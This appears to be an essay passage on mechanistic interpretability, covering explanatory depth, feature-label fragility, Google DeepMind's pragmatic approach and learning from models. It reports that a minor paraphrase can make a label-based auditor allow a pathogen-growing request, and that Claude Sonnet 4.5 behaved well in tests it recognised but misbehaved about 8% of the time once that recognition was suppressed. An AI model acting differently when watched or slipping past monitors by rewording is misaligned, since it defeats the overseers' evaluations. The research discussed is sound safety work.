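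By these standards, circuit explanations are falsifiable and causal, but they usually cover one task at a time, and researchers have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. They regard compact proofs as the most promising of the four methods they examine, though nobody has yet made them work for large models.

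The whole project also depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *explanatory optimism*. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems, given enough time and good explanations. This would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the assumption. The modular-addition network is an encouraging case because people could follow its surprising method once they had found it, although the method used mathematics they already knew.

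### When an explanation only feels right

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, toilets and locks. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how each device works, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop in ratings was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films. People seem to mistake being able to name a device's parts and see what it does for knowing how it works.

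Features in interpretability research usually come with a short label in plain English, which can be convincing even when it is wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme when they used sentences from another collection. Someone who had seen only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label.

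*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether rewording a request changes the labels of the features it activates. In the paper's main example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features with labels about cultivating microbes, so a safety auditor reading the labels would have blocked it. After a minor paraphrase, the most strongly activated features had labels about workplace culture, and the auditor would have allowed the request.

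Researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase in five families of models. With a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, the average overlap was equivalent to about 11 shared features when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about five when another model rephrased the whole sentence. Gemma 2 2B's features changed less, with about 17 or 18 shared after one synonym and 14 after a full rephrasing.

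Some of these changes may be correct, because the features describe the model's activations, and a fragile model can process two similar sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the single-word replacements. A synonym from a dictionary can also change what a sentence means. Ladner and Althoff trained an autoencoder that stayed much closer to GPT-2's activations when the wording changed, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain. They think this reflects the fragility of GPT-2. Either way, an auditor who relies on the labels can miss what she is looking for because of a small change in wording.

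### Is complete understanding worth pursuing?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, starts with the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on a *proxy task*, a concrete test that stands in for the larger goal.

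Its main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little about what was happening inside the model.

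Google DeepMind also reports being disappointed with sparse autoencoders. Its team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, and later concluded that this work had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team learned more by testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built from autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for.

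ARC published its tiny networks partly in reply. Language models can easily do the same tasks as these networks, so ARC thinks anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a network with a few hundred weights. A comment on Google DeepMind's announcement also objects that people can rarely predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have justified his work on mechanics by listing its applications.

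The two sides agree on most of the facts. Google DeepMind doesn't say that full reverse engineering is impossible, and ARC's failure with 432 weights is good evidence that it's very hard. They differ about how much understanding people will need. Subtracting a direction was enough to expose behaviour that occurs in 8% of tests. If a model would do something disastrous once in a billion conversations, testers would probably never see it, but an estimate based on the model's structure might reveal it. ARC lists estimating such small probabilities among its main applications, but can't yet do this for a large model.

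Google DeepMind still seeks understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. It suggests that researchers who think they understand a behaviour should predict, for example, the smallest change to a prompt that would stop it. Making such predictions is also a reasonable defence against the illusion of explanatory depth, because people have to use their explanation before they rate it.

### From the researcher to the model and back

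Nanda and colleagues used identities for the cosine and sine of a sum to explain how a network does clock addition. They can also prove those identities and use them to find the height of a tree, but the network can't do either. It multiplies and adds numbers in a way the identities describe, much as a planet moves in a way Newton's equations describe. So the network doesn't necessarily understand trigonometry just because researchers need trigonometry to understand its circuit. If their explanation matches the network's intermediate steps, they can conclude that the network contains a certain structure, which someone with a model-based account may count as understanding of clock addition.

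It is equally risky to infer that a model understands nothing because people don't understand how it works. People understood one another long before anyone knew what a neuron was. ARC's difficulties with the 432-weight network are evidence of how tangled its connections are, but they don't settle whether it understands what "second-largest" means.

Researchers may also want to learn about the world from a model. Some networks predict protein structures or read medical scans better than people do, and Sharkey and colleagues hope that these networks have learned something scientists don't yet know. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists don't have to understand a network before they can learn from it. She thinks the usual limit on our understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing we want to understand,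 rather than the model's complexity.

Sullivan compares two networks that classify photographs. One identifies skin cancer. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can help them understand which moles are dangerous even if they don't know how it works. The other network predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces. Its designers connected its success to a theory about hormones before birth, but it might have been responding to hairstyles, glasses or how people photograph themselves. Without independent evidence for the theory, the network's accuracy explains little about sexual orientation.

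In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues reported that their skin cancer classifier seemed more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors often put a ruler next to a mole that worries them. Researchers can check for this problem by cropping out the ruler, without knowing anything about the network's circuits, though an explanation of the network might have led them to it sooner. Someone who traced the ruler-detecting circuit through every layer would understand that part of the network very well but learn nothing from it about what makes a mole cancerous.
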